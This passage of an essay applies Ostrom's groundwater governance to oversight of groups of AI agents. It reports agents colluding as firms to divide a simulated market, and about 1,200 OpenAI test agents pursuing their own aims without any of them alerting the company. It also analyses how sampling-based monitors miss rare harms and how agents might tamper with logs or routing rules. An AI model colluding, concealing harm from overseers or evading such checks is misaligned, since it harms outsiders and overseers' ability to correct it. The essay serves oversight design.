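Passing problems upward works best when they harm a member of the group. West Basin users complained about Hawthorne because its pumping harmed them. If a group harms only outsiders, its members may have no reason to complain, and they are often the only ones who know what the group is doing.

Ostrom's study left out cases of this kind of harm, such as pollution that falls mainly on other people and cartels large enough to affect market prices. But AI agents can cause it, as they did when they acted as firms and divided up a simulated market.

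Suppose ten agents each gain 10 units from an arrangement that leaves outsiders 300 units worse off. The agents gain 100 in total, so society as a whole loses 200. If the agents share the gains fairly and settle their disputes quickly, the arrangement will probably last longer. If they also punish members for disloyalty, they may punish the one agent that reports the harm.

In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI test agents organised themselves and pursued their own aims. Investigators found only a handful that had considered alerting the company and none that did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

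The incident shows that a developer shouldn't count on hearing about a problem from the agents involved. Nobody had set these agents up to govern themselves, though, and agents with a clear duty to report might behave differently. According to Axios, the researchers investigating the incident had so much data that they relied heavily on AI agents to go through it, and those agents sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong.

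The outside overseer therefore needs records that the group can't edit and a way to hear from people the group affects. Los Angeles had a partial version of both. The watermaster's figures did not depend on any one user's honesty, and residents who pumped no water could vote on whether to create the district.

Who pays the monitor also matters. California paid a third of the watermaster's costs, and Blomquist and Ostrom explain that the state's citizens had their own interest in accurate information about groundwater. A monitor funded entirely by the group may be good at catching members who cheat one another, but it has little reason to report conduct that benefits them all.

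### How many actions people would have to read

A self-governing group could save people a lot of checking, but how much depends on how common its mistakes are and how much damage they do. Suppose a group has approved 10,000 of its own actions, and 100 of them are bad. An overseer who reads 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad action, because the chance that all 300 are harmless is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 per cent.

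If only one of the 10,000 actions is bad, the chance of finding it equals the share of actions the overseer reads, so the overseer has to read 9,500 to have a 95 per cent chance.

| Bad actions among 10,000 | Actions to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 100 | about 300 |
| 10 | about 2,600 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

An overseer can therefore check much less for faults that are frequent and mild. When one bad action turns up in the sample, the overseer learns that the group's own checks are failing and can look further. The other 99 bad actions will do some damage in the meantime, which is acceptable only if each does very little.

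Reading actions at random can't protect against a fault that is rare and grave. Even an overseer who reads 9,500 of 10,000 actions has a one in 20 chance of missing the only bad one, and finding it afterwards may be too late. If the overseer reads 300 random actions and all are fine, they can be fairly confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the total are bad, but that could still be about 100 actions.

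These figures hold only if the overseer recognises every bad action on reading it. If the overseer notices only half of them, finding at least one of 100 bad actions takes a sample of about 600. If only one action is bad, even reading all 10,000 gives only a 50 per cent chance of catching it.

A sample large enough to judge the group may be too small to deter any one agent. If an overseer reads 300 of 10,000 actions, each action has a 3 per cent chance of being read. If an agent gains 10 from a violation and risks only a fine, the fine must exceed 333 to outweigh the gain. The group's own monitoring would have to provide most of the deterrence.

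People can save more time by sorting the actions first. Suppose a simple program can pick out the 200 actions in 10,000 that could do serious or permanent damage, such as those that send money or change another company's systems. People could decide whether to approve each of these before it happens, and read a random 300 of the rest afterwards. They would then read 500 actions instead of 10,000.

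This depends on the program sorting actions correctly. If it misses a serious action, the random sample has only about a 3 per cent chance of including it. The operator should therefore test the sorting rule. The operator should also write it, because agents that could change the rule could decide which actions people see.

### Which jobs a group could take over

Routine checking is the easiest job to hand over to the agents, at least when a violation would harm them. If one agent overdraws a shared budget, a program can count the excess and the other agents have reason to object. People would still need to read a random sample of the group's decisions and approve the serious ones in advance, since agents that check one another can miss the same problems or each leave the checking to the others.

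A group could also make small, easily reversed corrections, such as suspending an agent for a few rounds or restoring an earlier version of a file, with the operator hearing any appeal. Only the developer should retrain an agent, and only the operator should change its basic instructions, because a group with either power could change what a member is trying to do or remove its willingness to object.

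Setting a group's purposes is a poor job to delegate to its agents, because most of the people who bear the consequences are outside the group. Törnberg would also leave this job to people, and adds that they must answer to those affected. An operator's oversight offers no protection when the operator itself sets a harmful goal, which is one reason to have a platform and the law oversee operators too.

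People should set the rules about who may vote and what goes into the logs, just as they set the purposes. If the agents could change those rules, they could gradually take over decisions people meant to keep. The agents could still propose changes, as the Los Angeles users did when they took their agreement to a judge.

The group itself could suspend an agent that keeps breaking the rules. But outsiders must still be able to stop the whole group without its cooperation, because agents pursuing a harmful aim together have little reason to vote to shut themselves down.

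This power could undermine self-governance if an operator used it every time it disliked a ration. The operator can guard against this by stating in advance when it will step in, for example after harm to outsiders or tampering with the logs. The courts in Los Angeles kept the power to enforce the pumping limits for decades and seldom had to use it. Once the judgments were final, the original users complied without formal penalties, and later legal action was against newcomers who had started pumping without buying water rights.
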